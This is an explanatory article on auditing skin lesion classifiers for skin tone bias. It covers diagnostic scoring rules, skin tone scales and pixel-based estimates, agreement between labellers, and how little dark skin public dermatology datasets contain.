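# Auditing skin lesion classifiers for skin tone bias

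## What skin lesion classifiers do, and why a lesion's shape and colour matter

A skin lesion classifier is a computer model that takes an image of a mole or other mark on the skin and returns a score for how likely the mark is to be cancer. Dermatologists can use the score as a second opinion, and general practitioners can use it to decide whom to refer. Most of these models were trained mainly on images of light skin, and several miss more cancers on dark skin than on light. An auditor checking for skin tone bias tries to find out whether a classifier has this fault, how large it is and what causes it. The auditor needs some knowledge of dermatology as well as statistics, because judging whether a model has learned the right features requires knowing what skin cancer looks like on both dark and light skin.

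### The diagnostic task

Melanoma arises from melanocytes, the cells that make pigment, and is the skin cancer most likely to kill. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma arise from keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the outer skin, and are much more common. All three have harmless lookalikes, including nevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratoses (waxy, wart-like growths). *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes melanoma diagnosis as a balance between missing an early melanoma and cutting out too many benign moles. Early melanomas are harder to diagnose because some are small, lack the typical structures or look just like a nevus.

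The images are either clinical or dermoscopic. A clinical image is an ordinary photograph taken with a phone or camera. A dermoscopic image is taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld lens that magnifies about ten times and uses fluid or polarised light to cut glare from the skin's surface, which reveals colours and structures in the upper layers of the skin. Much of what a dermatologist looks for in a dermoscopic image cannot be seen in a clinical one, and a classifier's accuracy on one kind is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other.

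The reference for both is biopsy. A surgeon removes tissue, a pathologist examines it under the microscope, and the pathologist's diagnosis is taken as correct. A lesion therefore has a reference diagnosis only if somebody thought it worth removing tissue. In *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994) studied 194 pigmented lesions that surgeons had removed. They excluded the many lesions that the dermatoscope had shown to be plainly harmless and that were not removed. Accuracy on biopsied lesions is therefore measured on a selected group, with a higher share of doubtful cases than among the lesions a phone user would photograph.

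### From pixels to a verdict

Most classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's numbers and adds up the products. A high sum means that a local pattern, such as an edge or a dark dot, is present. Later layers apply the same operation to the output of earlier ones, combining small patterns into larger ones. The last layer produces one number, the logit *z*, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters over many labelled images so that the scores move towards the labels. Training does not specify which features to use, such as a lesion's border or colour, so any pattern that helps to predict the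 label can influence the score, whether or not it has a medical meaning.

Newer classifiers often instead use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. Górecki, Tatka and Brusey (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, consider this an advantage for judging features like symmetry, which requires comparing distant parts of a lesion.

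To turn a classifier's score into a verdict, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the lesion counts as malignant. Suppose a classifier scores nine images. The four malignant ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five benign ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four cancers, a sensitivity of 75%, and clears four of the five benign lesions, a specificity of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the same classifier's sensitivity to 100% and reduces its specificity to 60%.

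The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random malignant image scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The nine images form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one malignant and one benign image. The malignant image scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.85. The AUC has a serious limitation for auditors because it depends only on how the images are ranked. If all nine scores were halved, the AUC would not change, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss all four cancers. A classifier could lower scores in this way for one group of patients and not another, and comparing the two groups' AUCs would not reveal it.

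Human readers face the same trade-off. Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% for melanoma. Primary care physicians reached 49.5% and 91.3%, so they seldom raised false alarms but missed about half of the melanomas. For AI systems, Górecki and colleagues give a pooled sensitivity of about 86.3% and specificity of about 78.4%, close to the experienced dermatologists' results. Such figures depend heavily on which images the testers chose. In another meta-analysis that Pham and colleagues discuss, only 3 of 53 AI studies were prospective, meaning that they followed patients forward from enrolment.

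### The ABCD rule

Long before neural networks, dermatologists had tried to turn their own judgement into something that a beginner could calculate. The best-known result is the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, which scores asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. (An older ABCD rule, from 1985, is for the naked eye, and its D stands for a diameter above 6 mm, as *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* explains.) The dermoscopic rule applies only to melanocytic lesions, so the clinician first has to exclude seborrhoeic keratoses, basal cell carcinomas and other marks that come from different cells. The total is

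score = 1.3 A + 0.1 B + 0.5 C + 0.5 D

and it runs from 1.0 to 8.9. Below 4.75 the lesion counts as benign. Between 4.75 and 5.45 it is suspicious, and the clinician should watch it closely or remove it. Above 5.45 it is probably a melanoma. The right-hand columns of the table work through one of the melanomas that Nachbar and colleagues illustrate.

| Criterion | What the clinician counts | Range | Weight | This lesion | Contribution |
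|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, asymmetry | Axes, out of two at right angles, across which the halves do not match | 0–2 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| B, border | Segments, out of eight, where the pigment stops abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C, colour | Colours present: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1–6 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D, dermoscopic structures | Structures present: network, homogeneous areas, streaks, dots, globules | 1–5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
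| Total | | | | | 7.4 |

A harmless mole from the same set scores 2.5 because it is symmetrical, has no abrupt edge, and contains two colours and three structures. In the scoring described in the tutorial page *ABCD Rule*, asymmetry covers colours and structures as well as the outline, so a perfectly round lesion can still get the full two points for asymmetry, and white counts as a colour only where the area is lighter than the skin next to it.

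The four criteria have unequal weights. Full asymmetry adds 2.6 points, while an abrupt edge all the way round adds only 0.8. Asymmetry counts for more because melanomas tend to spread unevenly, while most benign moles stay roughly round. Stolz and colleagues, who devised the rule, found asymmetry in both axes in 96% of melanomas and 24% of benign lesions, according to *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*.

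In the 1994 study, 64 of 69 melanomas and 10 of 103 nevi scored above 5.45, which gives that cut-off a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 90.3%. The lower cut-off of 4.75 would have caught the other five melanomas, but would also have led to the removal of more harmless moles. The scores overlapped, ranging from 2.0 to 7.0 for benign melanocytic lesions and from 4.8 to 8.8 for melanomas.

Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, had 40 experienced dermoscopists assess 108 lesions over the internet. Of the features in the ABCD rule, asymmetry in both axes had the strongest link with melanoma. The odds of finding it in a melanoma were 13.7 times those in a benign lesion, compared with 5.0 times for five or six colours. But the experts often disagreed about whether a lesion had these features. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is the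 agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.41 for asymmetry, 0.35 for colour and only 0.22 for border. An auditor testing whether a classifier uses the border should remember that experts do not agree very well on a lesion's border score.

### The seven-point checklist

The seven-point checklist, published in 1998, scores a lesion mostly on specific structures rather than overall shape. The three major criteria are worth 2 points each and the four minor criteria 1 point each, and a total of 3 or more suggests melanoma. The odds ratios below come from the tutorial page *7-Point Checklist*, which classes a criterion as major if its odds ratio is above 5.

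| Criterion | Appearance | Odds ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | Black, brown or grey mesh with irregular holes and thick lines | 5.19 | 2 |
| Blue-whitish veil | Diffuse, irregular grey-blue to whitish-blue area | 11.1 | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Irregular linear or dotted blood vessels | 7.42 | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | Uneven linear structures, separate from the network | 3.01 | 1 |
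| Irregular pigmentation | Dark areas of irregular shape or distribution | 4.90 | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | Round structures of varied size, unevenly spread | 2.93 | 1 |
| Regression structures | White scar-like areas or blue-grey speckling | 3.89 | 1 |

*Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, shows a lesion that scores 2 points for an atypical network, 1 for dark blotches and 1 for an area of regression, a total of 4. The biopsy found a melanoma 1 mm thick. On the original 342 lesions (117 melanomas and 225 atypical nevi), the checklist had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. In a later version, a single criterion is enough for suspicion, and De Rosa and colleagues give it a sensitivity of 85–93% and a specificity of 45–48%. This looser rule could not catch fewer melanomas on the same lesions with the same readings, so its figures must come from other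 lesions or other readers.

The weights of the criteria also vary between collections of lesions. In the internet study by Argenziano and colleagues, the odds ratio for the blue-whitish veil was 2.9, down from 11.1, and atypical vessels had no significant link with melanoma because they were rarely visible in the images. If a criterion's weight can change this much between collections, it may well change between light and dark skin.

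### What changes on dark skin

A brown lesion contrasts less with brown skin than with pale skin, so its edge is harder to trace. The border score depends on seeing where the pigment stops, and the rule for white depends on the colour of the surrounding skin, so both can change with the patient's skin tone even if the disease is the same. Inflammation and dilated blood vessels that look pink or red on light skin can look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Patterns of Basal Cell Carcinoma and Its Mimickers* notes that translucency and visible small vessels, two of the usual clues to basal cell carcinoma, may be faint or missing in dark-skinned patients.

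Clinicians can also be less accurate on dark skin. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of how well doctors and medical students diagnose skin disease in general. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 studies, higher in 3 and no different in 2. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Most of the studies were quizzes with pictures or written cases, and none took place where most patients have dark skin. It is therefore impossible to tell whether lower accuracy comes from a lack of practice, a real visual difficulty, or teaching that treats redness as the mark of inflammation.

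The location of the cancer also differs. Acral melanoma grows on the palms, on the soles and under the nails. *A Narrative Review of the Evolution of Diagnostic Techniques and Treatment Strategies* cites US registry data for 2006–2015 in which acral melanoma made up 33.6% of melanomas in Black patients, 23.1% in Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 9.3% in Hispanic white patients and 1% in non-Hispanic white patients. Its incidence was about the same in all groups, roughly 2 cases per million people a year. Its share is larger in Black patients because other melanomas, which are linked to sun exposure, are much rarer among them. *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans* reports a lower acral share, 16.7% for 2011–2015, but 63.8% of the melanomas it counted had no specific type recorded, so the true share is probably higher.

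This matters for the scoring rules because, as Pham and colleagues point out, most general dermoscopic algorithms assume ordinary skin. On palms and soles, dermatologists instead look at where the pigment lies relative to the ridges. Pigment along the ridges is a major warning sign, while pigment along the furrows more often means a benign mole. Under a nail, they look at the width, colour and regularity of the pigmented bands. A classifier that had learned only what melanoma looks like on a pale back or leg would have learned little about these patterns.

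In the US, Hispanic and Black patients are more likely than white patients to have melanoma diagnosed after it has spread. Figures cited by Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MST-AI*, show that the cancer had already reached nearby tissue, lymph nodes or distant organs at diagnosis in 12.6% of non-Hispanic white patients, 21.0% of Hispanic patients and 34.1% of non-Hispanic Black patients. *Trends in short-term survival from distant-stage cutaneous melanoma in the United States* reports national data for 2001–2013, with distant spread in 4.4% of white and 14.6% of Black patients. Stage strongly affects survival. Okobi, Abreo and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival*, report five-year relative survival of 99.4% for localised melanoma and 35.6% once it has reached distant organs. By group, survival was 93.2% for white, 84.7%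 for Hispanic and 67.6% for Black patients.

These registries record race and ethnicity, which are poor stand-ins for skin tone, and access to a dermatologist surely explains part of the gap. The numbers therefore do not show that melanoma is harder for doctors to detect on dark skin, but they do indicate which patients would be harmed most if a classifier wrongly reassured people with dark skin.

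Researchers have studied dermoscopic criteria far less on dark skin than on light skin, so auditors have little evidence on whether the ABCD rule or the seven-point checklist works well there. In *Skin of color representation in dermoscopy studies*, Fahmy, Karantza and colleagues (2023) found 159 studies that tested dermoscopic features for telling benign from malignant lesions. Only 21 reported skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Of these, nine included patients with type IV skin, three included type V, and none included type VI. Specialists have since agreed on adapted descriptions for types IV to VI, but according to Pham and colleagues, these have not yet been tested against outcomes.

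### The two questions of an audit

The ABCD rule can give the wrong answer, but anyone can check how a lesion's total score was calculated. A neural network's features are instead learned during training. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that people who entrust their health to such a system need to know that its decisions are medically sound. An auditor therefore needs to check both whether the model works equally well for everyone and whether its decisions have a sound medical basis.

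A classifier can use sound criteria without working equally well on all skin tones, and vice versa. One that strictly applied the ABCD rule would be using sound criteria but could still fail on lesions on the sole of the foot. Another might be equally accurate on light and dark skin in one hospital's images because it had learned to detect the ruler that staff placed beside suspicious lesions. It would lose that accuracy in a clinic where nobody uses a ruler.

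## Recording skin tone

An auditor has to sort images by skin tone before testing whether a classifier works equally well on light and dark skin. Sorting mistakes distort every later comparison. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin, but a third of the cancers in the "dark" group are actually on light skin in shadow. If the shadow doesn't affect the classifier, its measured sensitivity in that group is 70%, and the gap appears to be 20 percentage points instead of 30. If the shadow does make the classifier worse, the auditor may mistake the effect of poor lighting for an effect of skin tone.

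The choice of skin tone labels can reverse the result of an audit. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, trained a classifier on ISIC18, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopic images that has no skin tone labels. They labelled the test images with three versions of an automatic method and used each set of labels to compare the accuracy of the same predictions across skin tones. With one set, accuracy fell as the skin got darker. With another, it was lowest on the lightest and the darkest skin. With the third, it was lowest on the lightest skin and generally higher on darker skin.

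### The Fitzpatrick scale

Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to choose the dose of ultraviolet light for treating psoriasis in people with white skin (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, 2021). The scale originally had four types, from skin that burns easily to skin that tans easily. Types V and VI came later, V for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin and VI for dark skin of African origin. Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd (2018), in *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, point out that types I to IV describe a reaction to sunlight, while types V and VI describe pigment or ethnic origin.

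Clinicians usually assign a Fitzpatrick type based on what patients remember about burning and tanning. People tend to underestimate how sensitive their skin is to the sun, and when researchers repeated the questions a few months later, only two in three people gave themselves the same type. The types are also a poor guide to colour. In measurements that Del Bino and colleagues cite, the skin of people classed as type V in India and Thailand ranged from light to dark. Tanning also changes a person's skin tone but not their type.

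In many image datasets, annotators estimated the Fitzpatrick labels from photographs, without knowing how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) calls this the estimated type, as opposed to the clinical type that a doctor records in person. The estimated type is a judgement of colour, although the scale was not meant to measure colour. An auditor should find out which type a dataset contains.

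### Colour scales and instruments

The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, has ten shades, and the rater picks the one closest to the skin. The Pantone SkinTone Guide works the same way but has 138 swatches that differ in lightness and undertone. Staff hold a colorimeter against the skin to measure its colour under controlled light.

In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), Weir, Li and colleagues compared these methods with the Fitzpatrick scale on 64 patients at a New York cancer centre. They recruited 10 to 12 patients of each Fitzpatrick type and assessed 1,329 patches of skin, about half of them lesions. Two raters working independently reached a kappa of 0.75 on the Monk scale, but only 0.45 for lightness and 0.37 for undertone on the Pantone guide, probably because so many of its swatches look alike. Three colorimeter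 readings of the same spot had an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Weir and colleagues also tested how well each scale sorts skin by its measured colour. The Monk categories formed somewhat tighter groups than the Pantone or Fitzpatrick categories, but neighbouring categories overlapped heavily on all three scales. A Monk label is therefore repeatable, but it indicates the actual colour only roughly.

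Rating skin tone from photographs added further error. One rater assessed the same patients again from whole-body photographs at least four weeks later. Under white light, the new ratings averaged 0.7 Monk steps lighter than the rater's clinic ratings. Under cross-polarised light, they averaged only 0.15 steps darker. Skin tone computed from the pixels of dermoscopic images had almost no agreement with the colorimeter (intraclass correlations of 0.00 to 0.19). Many audits of dermoscopic classifiers rely on such estimates.

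The choice of scale can also affect whether an audit finds a problem. Weir and colleagues ran ADAE, a melanoma classifier that won a 2020 competition, on 587 lesions that dermatologists had just examined and not found suspicious. Lesions on skin with Monk shades 8 and 9 got higher malignancy scores on average, and the scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types. Weir and colleagues conclude that the Monk scale may be better at revealing such differences. But only 27 images were shade 8 and 11 were shade 9, while every Fitzpatrick type had at least 91. They measured difference as the largest gap between two cumulative score distributions, which tends to be larger in small samples even when the groups don't really differ. For groups of 11 and 53 images, the average gap due to chance is more than twice that for groups of 92 and 99. Small samples may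 therefore explain some of the Monk scale's apparent advantage.

### Computing skin tone from pixels

When a dataset has no labels, researchers often compute the individual typology angle (ITA). They convert the colour of the background skin to two numbers: L\*, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b\*, which is negative for blue and positive for yellow. Then

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) × 180/π

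and a larger angle means lighter skin. If b\* is 15 and L\* is 65, the fraction is 1 and the angle is 45°, which counts as "light". If the same skin is in shade and L\* drops to 50, the angle is 0°, which counts as "brown". In slightly deeper shade, with L\* at 40 and b\* still at 15, it is −34°, or "dark".

A bluish tint causes a different error. For a light pixel with L\* at 65 and b\* at −5, the formula gives −72°, which would indicate very dark skin. A variant of the arctangent that accounts for the signs gives 108°. Kalb and colleagues found that this change moved about 21.6% of the ISIC18 images from a darker type to the lightest. Their two most reliable versions agreed in classifying only eight images as type IV or darker. A dermatologist judged that these probably showed skin of type III or lighter, so the classification probably reflected dark images, not dark skin. *CAMEO* (2026)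 describes abandoning an ITA grouping for the same reason, after shadows, hair and lesion pigment had put images in the "dark" group.

In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) tested ITA on clinical images with uneven lighting. They cropped 920 patches of healthy skin by hand so that hair and lesions could not explain the errors. The patches came from PAD-UFES-20, a public dataset in which dermatologists assigned the Fitzpatrick types. The table lists the usual ITA bands beside their results.

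| Band | ITA | Fitzpatrick type usually assigned | Mean ITA of patches with that type | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | Above 55° | I | 49.0° | 110 |
| Light | 41° to 55° | II | 44.9° | 472 |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | III | 42.9° | 277 |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | IV | 43.9° | 46 |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | V | 30.9° | 12 |
| Dark | Below −30° | VI | −19.2° | 3 |

Type II is the only type whose mean ITA falls inside its own band. ITA matched the dermatologists' type for 22.9% of the patches, whereas labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. One type I patch in shadow was classified as type V, and one type V patch in bright light as type I. Some disagreement is expected, because ITA measures colour and the Fitzpatrick scale does not. The evidence for dark skin is also very limited, since all three type VI patches come from a single photograph. Still, the means for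 types I to IV differ by only about 6°, so moving the thresholds would not help much.

### How well labellers agree

Dermatologists also often disagree about skin type in a photograph. Groh and colleagues had three dermatologists label 320 textbook images, and any two chose the same type for only about half of the images, though they rarely differed by more than one type. Crowdworkers from two labelling companies agreed with the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with each other. ITA agreed with the dermatologists much less, even though Groh and colleagues had fitted its thresholds to the dermatologists' labels.

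More raters help up to a point. The average of three crowd ratings correlated with one dermatologist's labels at 0.74. With twelve ratings the correlation was 0.84, and it levelled off near 0.88. But averaging does not remove errors that the raters share. On 70 images where the two crowds differed by more than one type, the dermatologists correlated with each other at 0.59 to 0.66, while the crowds' correlations with them were as low as 0.32. Weir and colleagues also cite *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), in which Monk ratings varied with the annotators' region. Even with a ten-page protocol, two annotators of face photographs in *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) chose the same Monk shade only 38.8% of the time.

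General-purpose AI models can now label skin type too. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (Goyal, Adio and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label figures from orthopaedic journals, and compared its labels with a dermatologist's on 129 of them.

| Labels compared | Scale | Same label | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dermatologists (Groh and colleagues) | Fitzpatrick | 50–55% | 92–94% |
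| Crowd and dermatologist (Groh and colleagues) | Fitzpatrick | 38–58% | 79–94% |
| ITA and dermatologist (Groh and colleagues) | Fitzpatrick | 27–40% | 69–76% |
| GPT-4o and dermatologist (Goyal and colleagues) | Fitzpatrick | 45.7% | 90.7% |
| Two annotators (*Skin Tone in the Wild*) | Monk | 38.8% | 88% |

The check makes GPT-4o look better than it is, nearly as good as a dermatologist, because about 81% of the figures showed light skin. On such a set, a labeller can be within one step most of the time without distinguishing much between skin tones. When Goyal and colleagues merged the types into light, medium and dark, GPT-4o and the dermatologist agreed on 67.4% of the figures, with a kappa of 0.22. Calling every figure light would have matched about 81%. GPT-4o also rated skin 0.39 types darker on average, and averaging repeated runs would not remove this bias.

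Newer models may be better at classifying skin tone. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 sorted 153 burn photographs into types I–III and IV–VI, a much easier task than telling six types apart. They were right 83.8–91.9% of the time, while always choosing the more common group would have been right 81.0% of the time.

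For dermoscopic images, Khalkhali and colleagues built a program that removes the dark frame and the lesion before matching the remaining skin to the Monk scale. Its rank correlation with manual labels was 0.69. Since the ISIC archive does not record skin tone, this comparison can show that the program roughly agrees with people who view the same images, but not that either method correctly identifies the patient's skin tone.

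### Merging types into groups

Dark skin is scarce in most datasets, so auditors often merge the six types into three groups (I–II, III–IV and V–VI) or two. This makes the groups larger and removes some disagreements over neighbouring types, but it can also hide poor performance on one type. Suppose a classifier finds 32 of 40 cancers on type V skin and 5 of 10 on type VI. Its sensitivity is 80% on type V and 50% on type VI, but an auditor who merges them will report 74%. Reporting type VI separately gives an imprecise figure, however, because with only 10 cancers, one more detection would raise the sensitivity by 10 points.

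*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (Shah, Sankhe and colleagues, 2025) studied how merging skin type groups affects training. It compared classifiers trained on 165 clinical images each, taken from types I–II, types III–IV or both groups together, and repeated every experiment 20 times. On types I–II, the AUC was 0.87 for the classifier trained only on those types and 0.84 for the one trained on both groups. On types III–IV, it fell from 0.89 to 0.86, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because all the training sets were the same size, the merged set contained fewer images of each group, which could explain the lower AUCs even if merging the labels did no harm. The experiment is a reason to keep detailed labels for training, but it did not test how merging affects an audit.

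Another option is not to use groups. With an ITA boundary at 41°, skin at 40° is grouped with skin at 29° but not with skin at 42°. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) argues that such categories hide unfairness to people whose skin is unusual for their group. The paper describes each image by the full spread of ITA values across its skin pixels and measures how far this is from the typical training image. It also uses this distance to give rare tones more weight in training. Because the distance measures how unusual a skin tone is rather than how dark, very pale and very dark skin can both score high. An auditor interested in dark skin would do better to plot accuracy against a continuous measure of lightness.

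Continuous measurement does not correct bad lighting or make up for patients missing from the data. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) notes that most images in HAM10000, a widely used dermoscopic dataset, fall in types I and II. If a dataset contains hardly any dark skin, neither grouping images by skin tone nor fitting a curve across tones can reveal much about it.

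### Choosing a method

If the images have not yet been taken, it is best to record skin tone in person. A colorimeter reading takes a few seconds, and a Monk rating by two people is a reasonable substitute if there is no colorimeter. Staff should measure or rate skin tone at a fixed site, such as the inner upper arm, as well as beside the lesion. Palms and soles are lighter than the rest of the body, so assessing tone only beside the lesion could place a dark-skinned patient with acral melanoma in the light group.

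Auditors of an existing archive usually cannot contact the patients, so they have to rely on people judging skin tone from the images. About a dozen ratings per image, from raters in more than one region, capture most of the benefit of a crowd, and dermatologists can then review the images on which the raters disagree. In the larger dataset that Groh and colleagues labelled, the two crowds differed by more than one Fitzpatrick type on 1,365 images, few enough for experts to review. Crowd labelling works better for clinical images than for dermoscopic ones. When Weir and colleagues had a crowd label dermoscopic images, its labels matched the clinical Fitzpatrick type for 79.6% of type VI lesions but only 36.1% of type IV.

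Automatic estimates are practical for hundreds of thousands of images. They can pick out possible images of dark skin for people to check, and they can give a rough count once the auditor has measured the method's bias on a sample. When Goyal and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on the same 200 figures, it put 6.0% and then 5.0% in the dark group, but it changed the exact skin type it assigned to nearly a third of the figures. Individual labels this unstable are a weak basis for comparing accuracy between groups. An auditor who has nothing better should repeat the comparison with a second labelling method and treat any gap that disappears as unproven.

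## Counting the skin tones in a dataset

An auditor who has skin tone labels can count how many training and test images show dark skin. If few training images do, the classifier had little chance to learn what cancer looks like on dark skin. The auditor also can't precisely measure the classifier's sensitivity on dark skin if the test images include few cancers on it. Most public collections have both problems, and few record skin tone at all.

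### The main public collections

The largest public source of dermoscopic images is the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which gathers images from specialist clinics, mostly in Europe, the US and Australia. The archive includes HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images from Vienna and Queensland. Kalb and colleagues labelled these images, which they call ISIC18.

Fitzpatrick17k and Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) consist of clinical images. Groh and colleagues built Fitzpatrick17k from two online atlases of skin disease, and it covers 114 conditions. DDI is far smaller, and researchers at Stanford chose its images so that the light and dark skin tone groups would be similar in age, sex and diagnosis.

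| Collection | Origin | Images | Source of the diagnosis | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC archive | Specialist clinics, mostly in Europe, the US and Australia | About 81,000 dermoscopic, plus 401,059 close-ups from whole-body photographs | Biopsy for some, expert opinion or follow-up for others | Fitzpatrick type for 3,623 dermoscopic images, none of them V or VI |
| HAM10000 (part of ISIC) | Austria and Australia | 10,015 dermoscopic | Biopsy for some, follow-up, expert agreement or confocal microscopy for others | Not recorded |
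| Fitzpatrick17k | Two online atlases | 16,577 clinical | The atlas | Estimated from the image: 7,755 I–II, 6,089 III–IV, 2,168 V–VI |
| DDI | Stanford clinics, 2010–2020 | 656 clinical, from 570 patients | Biopsy | 208 I–II, 241 III–IV, 207 V–VI |

DDI merges skin types into three groups, so an auditor cannot use it to report results for type VI separately. Fitzpatrick17k has the most images of dark skin, but its skin type labels are estimates from photographs, and its diagnoses are only as reliable as the atlases they came from. Neither dataset contains dermoscopic images, so an audit of a dermoscopic classifier has to rely mainly on ISIC, where skin tone is mostly unknown.

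According to Górecki and colleagues, nearly all dermatology AI studies published between 2020 and 2025 still used collections released before 2020 as their main benchmarks.

### What the audits counted

The best-known audit is by Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*. They searched for every public dataset containing images of skin cancer and found 21 that anyone could download, with 106,950 images in total. Only 2,236 images (2.1%) came with a Fitzpatrick type. Another 200 belonged to a dataset that gave skin type only for its patients as a group. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

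Those 2,436 images come from three small datasets made in Brazil and Portugal, so their skin tone proportions may not hold for the other 98% of images. The datasets' countries of origin suggest that skin in the other images is not much darker, though. Of the 14 datasets that named their country of origin, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America or Oceania, and none came from Africa.

A later review, *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024), found little improvement. Of the 54 datasets it examined, all used in published research, only three recorded skin type: Fitzpatrick17k, DDI and PAD-UFES-20. PAD-UFES-20 is a Brazilian set of smartphone photographs on which the same researchers later tested ITA. It had one image of type VI skin, while Fitzpatrick17k had 635.

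*Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues, 2024) counted the dermoscopic images in ISIC that had both a diagnosis and a recorded Fitzpatrick type, and found 3,623 out of about 81,155. The paper says there were three times as many light images as dark ones, but its own counts are 3,019 and 604, or five to one. More importantly, the 16.7% of images it classes as dark is a misleading figure, because they are all type III or IV and there were no images of type V or VI.

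Estimating skin tone from pixels gives a different result for the same archive. Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, computed the ITA of 17,728 ISIC images and placed 1,407 of them (7.9%) in types V and VI. This figure is hard to believe because ITA readily misclassifies dark images as dark skin. In one class of lesions, 215 images were type VI and only eight were type V. Clinics in Barcelona, Vienna or Sydney are unlikely to see 27 times as many patients with type VI skin as with type V, but shadows and black image borders could easily produce that ratio.

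The largest count so far is by Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*. They combined 29 public datasets and removed duplicates, which left 1,135,082 images. Skin types V and VI made up 5.8% of these images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide.

The 5.8% is almost entirely an estimate, because fewer than 3% of the images had a recorded skin type and a model filled in the rest. On data held back from training, the model's F1 score for the exact type was 0.57, and on PAD-UFES-20 it was only 0.29. (F1 combines missed and false labels, and 1 is perfect.) Gröger and colleagues note that the estimated skin types are distributed much like the recorded ones, but a model trained on the recorded types would tend to reproduce that distribution anyway. The comparison with visits also needs care, since people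 see dermatologists for eczema and acne as well as for suspected cancer. Dark skin is clearly scarce in public data, but nobody knows its share to within a percentage point.

Published studies seldom report the skin tones in their datasets. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) cites a review of 70 studies of skin disease classifiers, only seven of which gave any information on skin tone for at least one dataset. Reviews often omit the subject too. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* found that 19 of 37 reviews did not address ethnicity or skin tone. Scarce data is only part of the reason. One of those 37 reviews identified 22 studies whose training data included at least 10% skin of colour, but none reported results by Fitzpatrick type.

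### Newer collections with more dark skin

Several recent collections include much more dark skin. For SCIN, researchers used Google Search advertisements to ask people in the US for photographs of their skin problems, and dermatologists labelled the photographs. Gröger and colleagues count 5,033 images in SCIN. PASSION contains photographs of children's skin conditions from Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania. Its stated size is 4,145 images, but the figures for the four countries add up to 4,901. DermaCon-IN has 5,450 images from India, with skin tone recorded on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales.

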